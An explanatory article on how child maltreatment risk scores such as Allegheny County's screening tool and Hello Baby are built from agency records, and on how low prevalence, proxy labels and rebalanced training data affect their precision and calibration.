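# Base rates and label quality in predicting child maltreatment and other rare harms from administrative records

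## How child maltreatment risk scores are built from agency records

A child maltreatment risk score is a number that estimates how likely a child is to come to serious harm, usually through the acts or neglect of a parent or other caregiver. A public agency computes the score with a statistical model, called a predictive risk model, that uses existing government records about the family, such as earlier reports of neglect or a parent's time in jail. Agencies rank children by score to help decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate, or which families with newborns to offer support.

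Serious maltreatment is rare, so it is hard to identify even with a good model. A separate difficulty is that child welfare databases mostly record an agency's own actions, such as opening an investigation, confirming an allegation, or removing a child from home. It is often unknown whether someone hurt the child.

### From a phone call to a court order

A case usually begins when someone calls a child abuse hotline. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs one of the most studied scoring systems. There, the caseworker who screens the call writes down the incident, the allegations, and the names of the child and the alleged perpetrator. The screener checks these details against official data, adds other members of the household, and looks everyone up in the county's data warehouse, a database that links records from many public services. The screener then generates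 a risk score from 1 to 20 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

The screener and a supervisor then decide whether to screen the report in for investigation or screen it out and close it. They have this discretion over what Pennsylvania calls general protective services reports, and the county built its tool for those reports. Such reports can indicate serious problems but sometimes reflect poverty, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) explained, while child protective services reports allege conduct that appears to meet the legal definition of abuse.

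If the county screens a report in, an investigator takes over. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The investigation ends with a formal finding. Substantiation means that the agency judged the maltreatment to have occurred. The standard is typically a "preponderance of evidence", according to *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026), a bulletin on the national data. Many less serious reports instead go to alternative response, in which the agency assesses the family and offers services without ruling on whether maltreatment happened. The agency can also open a case to provide services. Placing a child in out-of-home care, called removal, requires a judge's order.

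The table follows these steps, with national counts for the federal fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2024.

| Step | Who decides | Record it leaves | US count, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline call | The caller | A referral: names, allegations, source | About 4,365,000 referrals |
| Screening | Call screener and supervisor | Screened in or screened out | 2,058,720 referrals screened in |
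| Investigation | Investigator and agency | Substantiated or unsubstantiated | 532,228 children confirmed as victims |
| Removal | Judge | Court order and placement record | 170,955 children entering foster care |

Most of these counts come from *Child Maltreatment 2024*, the latest edition of an annual federal report, which the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* page dates to January 16, 2026. The foster care count comes from *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet by the Child Welfare League of America. The first two rows count referrals and the last two count children. One referral can name several children, so dividing one row by another gives no meaningful rate. Nationally, agencies confirmed 7.2 victims per 1,000 children. Among children who went through an investigation or an alternative response, agencies confirmed maltreatment for 15.8% and left the allegation unsubstantiated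 for 56.2%, according to an analysis of the federal report on the blog Child Welfare Monitor, also titled *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026).

Deaths are far rarer, with states reporting 1,773 from abuse or neglect in fiscal 2024, or about 2.4 for every 100,000 children. That was down from 1,979 the year before, but the drop is weak evidence that fewer children died. The combined decline in five states was larger than the national drop, and Child Welfare Monitor notes that all five attributed their declines to changes or errors in counting. Finkelhor and colleagues point out that Maryland, one of the five, had changed its definition.

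The national totals also leave out most of the reports that Pennsylvania's hotlines receive. In 2024 the state received 176,496 general protective services reports and 41,070 child protective services reports, and it sends only the child protective services reports to the federal database. The national figures therefore omit most of the reports that Allegheny County's tool was built to score, so the national rate of confirmed victims is a poor guide to how common any outcome is among the children the county scores.

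### From records to a score

To build a model, analysts need past cases with known outcomes. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they built the second version of the county's model. They started with 82,211 records from April 2010 through July 2014, each covering one child on one report. Some children appeared on several reports, so the records covered 46,507 different children. To develop the model, they kept only the 45,801 records in which the county had screened the child in for an in-person investigation.

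Each record included 451 predictors, facts that might help forecast the outcome, drawn from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. They included the number of reports about the child in the previous 90 days, the months a parent had spent in the county jail and, less obviously, whether the call came in the morning. A predictor is usable only if the county knows it when a screener takes the call, because that is when the screener needs the score.

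The model also needs a label, the recorded event that it learns to predict. The team used placement in out-of-home care within two years of the report. They followed outcomes until July 31, 2016, two years after the last report in the data, so every report had a full two-year follow-up. The county's real concern, or target outcome, is serious maltreatment. The records do not show this harm directly, so placement serves as a proxy label for it.

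The team then divided the records into a set of 32,224 to train the model and a set of 13,577 to test it. A model can fit accidental patterns in its training data, so its accuracy on those cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. In the first version of the tool, siblings could be split between the two sets, so some families in the test set were also in the training set, and the published accuracy was too high. For the second version, the team put all the children on a report in the same set.

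The team compared four statistical methods and chose LASSO, a form of regression that gives each predictor a weight and sets the weight to zero where a predictor adds little. LASSO kept 126 of the 451 predictors. For each new case, the model combines the weighted predictors to estimate the probability that the child will enter out-of-home care within two years.

Screeners see a ventile score from 1 to 20 instead of that probability. To create the scores, the team sorted the child records by predicted probability and divided them into 20 equal groups. The 5% of records with the highest predictions score 20, the next 5% score 19, and so on down to 1. The score shows a child's rank, not the chance of removal, so a child who scores 20 is not necessarily twice as likely to be removed as a child who scores 10.

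When a report names several children, the tool gives the report the highest score among them, so a report about four children has four chances to reach 18. This helps explain why 24% of all reports met the county's definition of high risk under the rules for the second version, even though the scale is built so that scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child records. The definition required a score in that range and a child aged 16 or younger.

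### Measuring how well a score sorts children

Suppose an agency scores 1,000 children and flags the 50 with the highest scores, those in ventile 20. Over the next two years, 20 of the 1,000 have the outcome the model was built to predict, including 10 of the 50 the agency flagged.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 940 | 950 |
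| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all scored children who have the outcome within the stated period. If 20 of 1,000 children have it, the prevalence is 2%, which is realistic for some uses. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) found in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* that about 18 of every 1,000 children born in Allegheny County between 2012 and 2015 were removed from home before they turned three.

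Precision is the share of flagged children who have the outcome, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Recall is the share of children with the outcome whom the agency flagged, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Precision matters to a flagged family, and recall matters to anyone asking how many children with the outcome the agency missed.

The false positive rate is the share of children without the outcome whom the agency flagged. In this table it is 40 of 980, or about 4%. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 80% because the same 40 children are among only 50 who were flagged.

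Precision, recall and the false positive rate all change if the agency flags 100 children instead of 50. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the whole ranking without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen child with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen child without it. Pairing each of the 20 children with the outcome with each of the 980 without it gives 19,600 pairs. If the child with the outcome has the higher score in 15,680 of them, the AUC is 0.80. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because the AUC averages over all pairs, it cannot be used to work out how many of the 50 flagged children have the outcome.

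When analysts fill in such a table from real data, the columns show the recorded label. For the Allegheny tool, "has the outcome" means that the child entered out-of-home care. A family that the county flagged but whose child was not later removed therefore counts as a false positive, even if the child was maltreated.

### The systems and their present status

*Vulnerable children* (2012), from New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, set out an early plan for scoring children. A model by University of Auckland researchers would score children under two whose families received welfare benefits, predicting whether they would have a substantiated finding of maltreatment by age five. The proposal called for a full ethical evaluation before any use, and New Zealand never put the model into practice.

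Allegheny County began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to score hotline reports. Before then, its screeners had no formal assessment tool. They screened out about one in four of the cases that the model ranked as highest-risk and sent almost half of those it ranked as lowest-risk for investigation. The first version used one model to predict removal from the home and another to predict a new report about a child whom the county had screened out, and it showed the screener the higher of the two scores. The second version, introduced in late 2018, predicts only removal. The developers dropped the other model partly because repeated calls about a custody dispute could raise its score.

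The county has also changed what a score triggers. Under the rules it described in April 2024, if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 is in the household, the default is to investigate. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the default is to close the report. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. When either default applies, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of a number.

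The tool is still in use in 2026, probably in its third version or a later one. The county's current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, gives no version number, but the county's 2024 paper labels scores for July 2019 to December 2020 "V3".

Hello Baby, which the county piloted in September 2020, scores newborns whether or not anyone has reported a concern. The county runs the model six weeks after birth to predict removal before the child's third birthday, and it offers its most intensive support to families in the top 5%. Parents can opt out of the scoring by returning a postcard, and they must consent before any services begin. In April 2025, Vaithianathan and colleagues described the model as fully operational.

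Other places have since adopted similar tools for hotline screening or for supervising investigations. FREOPP, a think tank that advocates their use, lists Los Angeles County, three Colorado counties, Northampton County in Pennsylvania, and the state of Idaho. The US Justice Department was reportedly examining Allegheny's tool in 2023, after the Associated Press raised concerns about bias and transparency, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). The county replied that staff make the final decisions and that the evidence suggested the tool had narrowed racial disparities in screening.

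Federal policy now favors wider use of predictive models. On March 5, 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that oversees child welfare funding, published the issue brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*. It encourages states to build the models into hotline screening and risk assessment, and suggests also using them to supervise open investigations, monitor children who stay at home, assign staff, and match children with foster caregivers. ACF mainly supports this by comparing the models with the manual checklists that most agencies still use, which it describes as slow to complete, prone to human error, and minimally accurate. Open Minds' *ACF Offers 10 States $6 Million In Funding To Pilot Predictive Analytics* reports that the agency has also offered $6 million for up to 10 pilot projects. The pilots are meant to identify lower-risk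 cases that agencies can safely divert from the child welfare system, and high-risk cases that need immediate attention and foster care placement.

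## Why low prevalence limits the precision of a flag

Allegheny County has two models, and the one that ranks children more accurately has much lower precision. Hello Baby, the model for newborns, has an AUC of 0.93, but the county removed only about 20% of the children in the model's top 5% before they turned three. The second version of the hotline tool has an AUC of 0.76, yet about 55% of the children who scored 20 entered out-of-home care within two years.

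The difference in prevalence explains the reversal. Removal before age three is rare among all newborns, while removal within two years is common among reported children whom the county has chosen to investigate.

### Calculating precision from prevalence

Some of the children an agency flags will have the outcome and some will not. Recall determines how many correct flags there are, and the false positive rate determines how many false ones. But each rate applies to a group whose size depends on prevalence. As shares of everyone scored:

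- correct flags = recall × prevalence
- false flags = false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Together these give the formula for precision:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

In the earlier example of 1,000 children, 20 had the outcome, recall was 50% and the false positive rate was about 4%. That gave 10 correct flags, 40 false ones and a precision of 20%. Suppose instead that only 2 of the 1,000 children have the outcome, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same. There is then 1 correct flag and about 41 false ones, so precision falls to 2.4%. The model separates the two groups as well as before, but precision is lower because far fewer children have the outcome.

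The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, and it is simpler in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

In the example, the odds before a flag are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate, is 12.25. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 4, which is the same 20% precision. The likelihood ratio measures how well the flag separates the two groups, and the starting odds reflect how common the outcome is in the population. When an outcome is rare, halving its prevalence roughly halves precision.

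Even an excellent test can give unreliable positives in a population where the condition is very rare. Munro (2004), in *A simpler way to understand the results of risk assessment instruments*, retells an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer about HIV testing in Germany. The full test sequence had a recall of 99.9% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. Among gay men, 1.5% of whom had the virus, about 150 of every 151 positive results were correct. About 1 in 10,000 men with no known risk factors had the virus, so only one in two of their positive results was correct. One of Gigerenzer's students visited 20 German health centers, presented himself as a low-risk client and asked what a positive result would mean. Ten counselors told him that a positive result would be absolutely certain, and none gave an answer close to 50%.

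### The ceiling on precision

Precision also has an upper limit that depends only on prevalence and on how many children the agency flags. Since correct flags equal recall × prevalence, the formula can be written as:

precision = recall × (prevalence ÷ share flagged)

Recall cannot exceed 100%, so precision cannot exceed prevalence divided by the share of children flagged. If 20 of 1,000 children have the outcome and the agency flags 50, at least 30 flags are false, so even a perfect ranking would have a precision of only 40%. This limit is below 100% only when an agency flags more children than have the outcome.

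Hello Baby flags many more children than the county later removes. Vaithianathan and colleagues built it with records of 52,520 births, among which the removal rate was 18.13 per 1,000. Its priority group is the top 5%, so its precision can be at most 1.813 ÷ 5, or about 36%. In the 13,155 births that the team kept for testing, the top 5% included 54.1% of the children whom the county later removed. Multiplying that maximum by this recall gives a precision of 19.6%. The team measured 19.9%, and the small gap could be because removals were slightly more common in the test births than in the full data.

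The ceiling also shows that the published paper swaps precision and recall. Its abstract reports "recall of 19.93%, and precision of 54.10%", and its table of accuracy figures makes the same mistake. The top 5% of the test births is about 658 children, so a precision of 54.1% would mean that the county removed about 356 of them. But at 18.13 per 1,000, there were only about 239 removals among all 13,155 births. The paper's main text correctly describes 19.9% as the removal rate in the priority group and 54% as that group's share of all removals. About four in five flags were therefore wrong, although the abstract implies that most were right.

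### Why the weaker model has more precise flags

The hotline tool's high-risk rule is a useful comparison because its recall is almost the same as Hello Baby's. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that the rule, which applies to scores of 18 or higher, flagged 23.8% of reports in the test data, with a precision of 47.6% and a recall of 53.7%. These figures imply a prevalence of about 21% among investigated reports, rather than among all hotline calls. (The main text of their report gives slightly different rounded figures, which imply about 20%.)

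| | Hello Baby, top 5% | Hotline tool, high-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Removal before age three | Removal within two years |
| Prevalence | 1.8% of births | About 21% of investigated reports |
| Share flagged | 5% | 23.8% |
| Recall | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| False positive rate | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | About 13 | About 3.4 |
| Ceiling on precision | 36% | 89% |
| Precision | 19.9% | 47.6% |

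The hotline rule wrongly flags almost four times as large a share of the cases without the outcome as Hello Baby does, but its precision is more than twice as high because the outcome is more common among its cases. Before any flag, the odds of the outcome are about 1 to 4 for the hotline rule and about 1 to 54 for Hello Baby.

Swapping the two populations in the calculation reverses the result. Hello Baby's recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 78% at the hotline's 21% prevalence, while the hotline rule's rates would give about 6% among newborns. Precision falls further for rarer outcomes. The Hello Baby data also record deaths and near-deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment, which occurred 1.77 times per 1,000 births. A flag that separated these cases as well as Hello Baby separates removals would have a precision of about 2%. Even with a perfect ranking,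 precision could not exceed 3.5% if the county still flagged 5% of births.

These calculations isolate the effect of prevalence by holding recall and the false positive rate fixed. Both would probably change if either model were used in the other setting, so the calculations do not predict how it would perform there. Among all newborns, a model can easily separate a family with a long record of agency contact from the many families with little or none. Families who have all been reported and investigated are more alike, so they are harder to rank. This probably explains part of the gap between the two AUCs, and Hello Baby would therefore be unlikely to reach 78% in practice.

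### The early history of the argument

Psychologists identified this problem long before agencies had administrative databases. In *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, Rosen (1954) used suicide to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) held that a psychological test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rate alone.

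When an outcome is rare, predicting that it will never happen is usually right. Predicting that the county would remove none of the Hello Baby children would be right for about 98% of them, while predicting removal for only the top 5% would be right for about 95%. Flagging increases the number of correct predictions only when precision is above 50%, because each false flag cancels out a correct one. Precision is just above 50% for children who scored 20 on the hotline tool and far below 50% for Hello Baby's priority group. Counting correct predictions treats a missed child and an unnecessary flag as equally bad, but an agency offering voluntary help might reasonably weigh them differently.

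By the early 1970s, American researchers were considering national health screening as one way to combat child abuse. In *Child Abuse Screening*, Daniel (1977) calculated the errors to expect if a national program used a screening instrument developed in a study of families, under several assumptions about how common abuse was. The program would wrongly label some families as abusive or potentially abusive, and would miss some abusive families. At every assumed prevalence, the expected errors suggested "low practical utility and an unacceptably large social cost".

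Lealman, Haigh and colleagues used information available at birth to assess 2,802 infants born in Bradford, England, in 1979. They classed 18% as at risk, and two-thirds of the abuse that followed was in this group, so precision was only about 3.7 times the prevalence (67 ÷ 18). If 2% of the infants had suffered abuse, for example, the roughly 504 flagged infants would have included about 37 of the 56 victims and about 467 false positives.

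The same division can show that a plausible risk factor is useless for targeting. Medical Xpress (2013) reported findings from an English study of 14,252 families involving Professor Browne. Young first-time mothers with socio-economic problems made up 30% of the population but only 10% of abuse cases. Flagging them all would give a precision of one-third of the prevalence, so an agency would do better choosing families at random. A parent's own history of childhood abuse or neglect was much more informative. In the general population, 2% of parents reported it, compared with 20% of abusive parents. A flag based on that history would multiply the odds by about ten, but it would miss 80% of the abusive parents.

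Munro (2004) illustrated the effect of prevalence by applying one instrument to two imaginary groups of 1,000 families. The instrument, made for screening hotline reports, had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 26%. In a group of reported families where 40% were abusive, it would flag 276 abusive families and 156 others, a precision of 64%. In the general population, where Munro assumed a prevalence of 0.4% based on the number of children on English child protection registers, it would flag 3 abusive families and 259 others. That is a precision of about 1%, although the paper misprints it as 0.12, or 12%. Munro (2019), in *Predictive analytics in child protection*, gave the same warning about models built from large databases. In an example with 90% recall, a 20% false positive rate and 10% prevalence, two-thirds of the flags were false.

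Even a flag with a very low false positive rate can have low precision when the outcome is rare. *The Value of a Checklist for Child Abuse in Out-of-Hours Primary Care* compared Dutch clinicians' checklist results with reports to child protection services over the next ten months. The checklist was positive for only 1.8% of the 5,531 children who were not reported, but that produced 99 false positives. It was also positive for 9 of the 61 children who were reported, so its precision was 8.3%.

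Evidence of this kind led some health bodies to oppose screening or decline to endorse it. *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), a New Zealand study of a possible national model, reviewed their positions. A Canadian task force recommended against screening for maltreatment in 2000, citing high false positive rates and the harm of labeling parents as potential abusers. In 2004, its US counterpart found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening. Another review concluded that no existing tool was precise enough to identify abusive families. It added that agencies could still use such tools to offer support if they described families as "high priority for services" instead of "high risk".

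### New Zealand's two models

New Zealand researchers built models for two populations and checked both against the same recorded outcome, a substantiated finding of maltreatment by age five. The effect of prevalence is therefore easier to see in their results than in those from Allegheny County, where the two models predict removal over different periods.

The earlier model covered children whose families received welfare benefits before the child turned two. A 2012 report by University of Auckland researchers found that 5.4% of all New Zealand children born between January 2003 and June 2006 had a finding by age five. The rate was about 13% among the children on benefits and 1.4% among those whose families never received them. *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013) reported an AUC of 0.76 for the model. In the 10% of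 cases with the highest scores, 47.8% of the children had a finding by age five. The 2012 report estimated that a service for this group would reach 1,425 children a year, of whom 681 would have a finding and 744 would not.

The 2014 study extended the idea to nearly all newborns. Its models predicted a finding by age two with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89. The team applied one model to 62,273 children born in 2007 and followed them to age five. Only 25.5% of the children with scores in the top 10% had a finding. As in Allegheny County, the models with the higher AUC had lower precision.

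Prevalence seems to account for nearly all of this difference. Being in the top 10% multiplied a child's odds of a finding by about 6 in the benefit model and about 7 in the model for all births, so the two flags separated children about equally well. But the starting odds were about 1 to 6.5 for children on benefits and 1 to 20 for all births. The comparison is imperfect because the models used different birth years and predictors.

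Limiting the model to families on benefits already selected higher-risk children. The top 10% of children in that model made up only about 2% of all New Zealand children under two. When the 2014 team flagged only the top 2% of all births, precision rose to 37%. However, the earlier model could never have flagged the 17% of children with findings who were not on a benefit before age two.

The 2014 study's results at many cut-offs show the trade-off between precision and recall. The ceiling in the last column follows from the study's counts.

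| Group flagged | Children flagged | False positives | Precision | Recall | Ceiling on precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 623 | 360 | 42.2% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Top 5% | 3,114 | 2,163 | 30.5% | 31.6% | 97% |
| Top 10% | 6,227 | 4,642 | 25.5% | 52.7% | 48% |
| Top 20% | 12,455 | 10,197 | 18.1% | 75.1% | 24% |
| Everyone | 62,273 | 59,265 | 4.8% | 100% | 4.8% |

Low prevalence does not limit precision when a model flags only the top 1% of children, so precision there is below 100% only because the model ranks children imperfectly. If the flag covers the top 20%, even a perfect model would be wrong about three-quarters of the children it flagged. A better model could therefore greatly improve the selection of a small priority group but do much less for a program that must serve a fifth of all families.

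### Why AUC hides prevalence

AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one child with the outcome and one without, that the model ranks correctly. Adding children without the outcome creates more pairs but doesn't change that share, as long as the new children resemble the old ones. Suppose the earlier example had 9,800 children without the outcome instead of 980. The AUC would still be 0.80, recall 50%, and the false positive rate about 4%. But the agency would make 400 false flags alongside its 10 correct ones, and precision would fall from 20% to 2.4%.

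This makes it risky to compare AUCs across fields. The New Zealand researchers noted that their AUC of 0.76 was similar to the accuracy of mammograms in women without symptoms of breast cancer. They also noted that findings of maltreatment were more than 20 times as common as breast cancer was among the women New Zealand screened. They used this difference in prevalence to argue that screening children was reasonable, but it also makes precision very different at similar AUCs. The benefit model's top 10% had a precision of almost 48%. A flag with the same likelihood ratio would have a precision of about 1.5% for a disease that affects 0.25% of people.

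A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves from the highest scores to the lowest. The precision and recall columns in the table above give five points on such a curve. Random scores would produce a flat line at the prevalence, here 4.8%, so a reader can see both how much the model improves on chance and what share of its flags are wrong. An agency that knows how many families it can serve can find its position on the curve.

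Analysts often summarize the curve by the area beneath it, which they usually estimate with average precision. Average precision rises with prevalence, so analysts cannot use it to tell whether a hotline model ranks children better than a model for newborns. It also depends heavily on the very top of the ranking. Suppose a model ranks 100 children, and the two who have the outcome are in 2nd and 50th place. Average precision is the mean of the precision at those two places, 1/2 and 2/50, which is 0.27. Moving the child in 2nd place up to 1st raises it to 0.52, while moving the other child from 50th to 49th leaves it at 0.27. Both moves raise AUC by the same amount, because each corrects the order of one of the 196 pairs made up of a child with the outcome and a child without it.

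Average precision's emphasis on the top of the ranking suits a program with a few intensive places. It can also favor a model that improves the ranking mainly for a group with more recorded outcomes, since that group will tend to fill the highest ranks. It suits Allegheny's hotline less well, because the county also uses low scores to recommend closing reports. When the developers compared methods for the hotline tool, LASSO and XGBoost had almost identical AUCs of about 0.76. Among the reports that each would have marked as low-risk, 7.6% of LASSO's and 4.4% of XGBoost's led to a removal. Those groups were small, so the difference may be partly chance. The county needs the error rates at the cut-offs it uses, because neither AUC nor average precision would reveal much about such a difference.

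### How the choice of outcome changes precision

An agency can also raise precision by counting a more common outcome, while keeping the same model and flagging the same children. In the 2014 New Zealand study, 31% of the children in the top 5% had a substantiated finding by age five, but 57% had at least one notification (a report of concern about the child). Following the children for longer also raises precision. In the study's projections to age ten, about 40% of the same group had a finding and 70% had a notification.

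Predicting rarer and more serious outcomes lowers precision and also makes a model harder to build. In the 2012 New Zealand report, a model for findings of neglect had an AUC of 0.79, but a model for findings of physical or sexual abuse had an AUC of only 0.68. Only 1.7% of the children on benefits had a finding of physical or sexual abuse. The 2014 team concluded that it was not feasible to build a model for substantiated physical abuse or for hospital admissions with injuries linked to maltreatment, partly because these events were so rare. In Allegheny County, there were only about 93 deaths and near-deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment among children born over four years. Hello Baby's developers judged physical harm too rare to be a good training target and instead used removal, which was about ten times as common.

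## Whether predicted probabilities match recorded rates

A model can rank children perfectly and still give badly wrong probabilities. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 children had the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of those 20 a 3% risk and each of the other 980 a 1% risk. Every child with the outcome ranks above every child without it, so the AUC is 1. But the outcome rate was 100% among the children given 3% and 0% among those given 1%.

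A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities agree with observed rates, but a calibrated model may not distinguish between children. If 2% of 1,000 children have the outcome, a model that gives every child a 2% risk is correct for the group, but its AUC is 0.5 because it ranks no child above another. An agency that only wants to fill 50 places on a program can rely on a model's ranking of children by risk. It also needs calibration if it wants to tell a supervisor how likely removal is, or to act only above a chosen level of risk.

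### Calibration overall, across the range and within groups

The simplest check compares the average prediction with the overall rate. The model that gave risks of 3% and 1% fails this check, because its average prediction is 1.04% but the true rate is 2%.

A model can pass this check and still predict the wrong risk for every child. In the earlier example, 10 of the 50 flagged children had the outcome, as did 10 of the other 950. A model that gave the flagged children a 30% risk and the others 0.5% would correctly predict about 20 cases in total. But it would overstate the risk for the flagged children, whose true rate was 20%, and understate it by about half for the others, whose true rate was about 1%.

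To find such errors, analysts plot observed rates against predicted probabilities in a calibration curve. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, describe two numbers that summarize the comparison, based on the logarithm of the odds. The calibration intercept should be 0, and a negative value means predictions are too high on average. The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower value means predictions are too extreme. The model that gave 30% and 0.5% has a slope of about 0.7.

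Analysts can repeat these checks within groups, such as Black and White children. In Allegheny County the screener sees a score instead of a probability, so the natural test is whether the same score goes with the same removal rate in every group. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, write this condition as:

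P(removal | score = s, group = g) = P(removal | score = s), for every score s and group g

### Rebalanced training data

Developers often treat an outcome's rarity as a defect in the training data and make the outcome artificially common. Random undersampling discards cases without the outcome until the two classes are the same size, and random oversampling duplicates cases that have the outcome. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial cases of the outcome by interpolating between real ones.

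Researchers usually rebalance training data because a model trained on the original data seems to miss every case. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated an outcome with a prevalence of 1%, models typically had a recall of 0% at a cut-off of 50%. The cut-off was the problem, because hardly anyone has a 50% risk of such a rare outcome. Lowering it improved recall about as much as rebalancing did.

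Rebalancing also distorts the probabilities. If half of the training cases have the outcome, the model's odds are too high by a constant factor:

odds after balancing = true odds × (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence

At Hello Baby's prevalence of 1.8%, the factor is 98.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 55. A child with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 55 gives about 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

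| True risk | Risk from a model trained on balanced data, at 1.8% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 36% |
| 1.8% | 50% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 20% | 93% |

Vaithianathan and colleagues do not describe any rebalancing for Hello Baby, so the table only illustrates how large the effect would be for an outcome this rare.

The correction reverses the multiplication. For any mix of training cases:

true odds = model's odds × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − training share) ÷ training share]

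Here the training share is the proportion of training cases with the outcome. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the same correction as a number to subtract from the model's intercept, its constant term. If prevalence is 1.8% and half the training cases have the outcome, that number is the natural logarithm of 55, or about 4. The correction doesn't change the weights on the predictors, so the ranking of cases stays the same.

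King and Zeng had a good reason to select cases by outcome. They studied wars, which occurred in only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries. A researcher who collects new data on every war and a small sample of the peaceful pairs can save up to 99% of the variable cost of data collection, then correct the predicted probabilities for the sampling. A county with a data warehouse already has all its records, so undersampling discards information and saves very little.

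Later experiments confirm the size of the distortion. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in each of 24 scenarios. At 1% prevalence, rebalanced models had median calibration intercepts of −4.5 or lower, close to the −4.6 that the formula predicts. Rebalancing did not improve AUC. Adjusting the intercept afterward brought it back to about zero in almost every scenario. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (2024), Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues similarly found that a formula that corrects for undersampling or oversampling generally improved calibration and left AUC unchanged.

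Adjusting the intercept does not always restore calibration after rebalancing. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested more flexible methods, including random forests and XGBoost, at prevalences down to 2%. Models trained on the original data were always calibrated at least as well as rebalanced ones. Some rebalanced models stayed miscalibrated after an intercept adjustment, because it moves every prediction by the same amount in log-odds and so cannot correct a calibration curve with the wrong shape.

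Liu (2026) reports better results in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, where a single recalibration step reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates by up to 66%, with almost no loss of AUC. Liu's methods can also change the slope or bend the curve, which may explain the difference. Liu also found that the odds formula fails for SMOTE, because adding artificial cases changes the mix of characteristics among children with the outcome in the training data, as well as their number.

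Real data show the same pattern as simulations. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Rebalancing produced no systematic gain in AUC and generally worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

One of the ten datasets, used to predict low blood sugar in intensive care, had a prevalence of 1.85%, almost the same as Hello Baby's. Undersampling raised the model's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, the only clear gain in the study, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. That is more than six times the score of about 0.018 that would result from giving every reading the same 1.85% risk. The model trained without undersampling was also poorly calibrated, with a slope of only 0.11, so avoiding undersampling does not guarantee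 good probabilities.

Researchers who use SMOTE rarely check for this damage. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, covers 71 empirical studies, and none of them reports a measure of calibration.

Weighting the rare class more heavily in training has much the same effect as duplicating its cases. For the second hotline tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues considered an XGBoost model trained with each removal weighted 4.43 times as heavily as a non-removal. A child with a true risk of 10% would then get a predicted risk of about 33%. The county chose LASSO instead. The weighting would have mattered little to screeners anyway, because the scores from 1 to 20 depend only on how children rank by predicted risk, and multiplying every child's odds by the same number does not change the ranking.

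### When the law or the records change

The same arithmetic applies if the outcome becomes more or less common after the developers train the model. Suppose a county removes 20% of investigated children while it is collecting training data, and 15% a few years later. If the children with and without the outcome otherwise look the same as before, every child's odds should fall by a factor of about 0.7. A prediction of 50% should become 41%, and one of 10% should become 7%. An uncorrected model would still predict 50% and 10%. Its AUC would not change, so monitoring AUC would not reveal the problem.

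From December 31, 2014, Pennsylvania required more categories of people to report suspected maltreatment, and the number of reports rose. The training data for both versions of Allegheny's hotline tool end shortly before this change, but both versions scored reports made after it.

Chouldechova and colleagues expected the change in the law to worsen predictions of new reports, since it directly affected how often people made them. They thought predictions of removal would probably worsen less, because the risk factors for removal might stay much the same. They did not yet have enough data from after the change to check.

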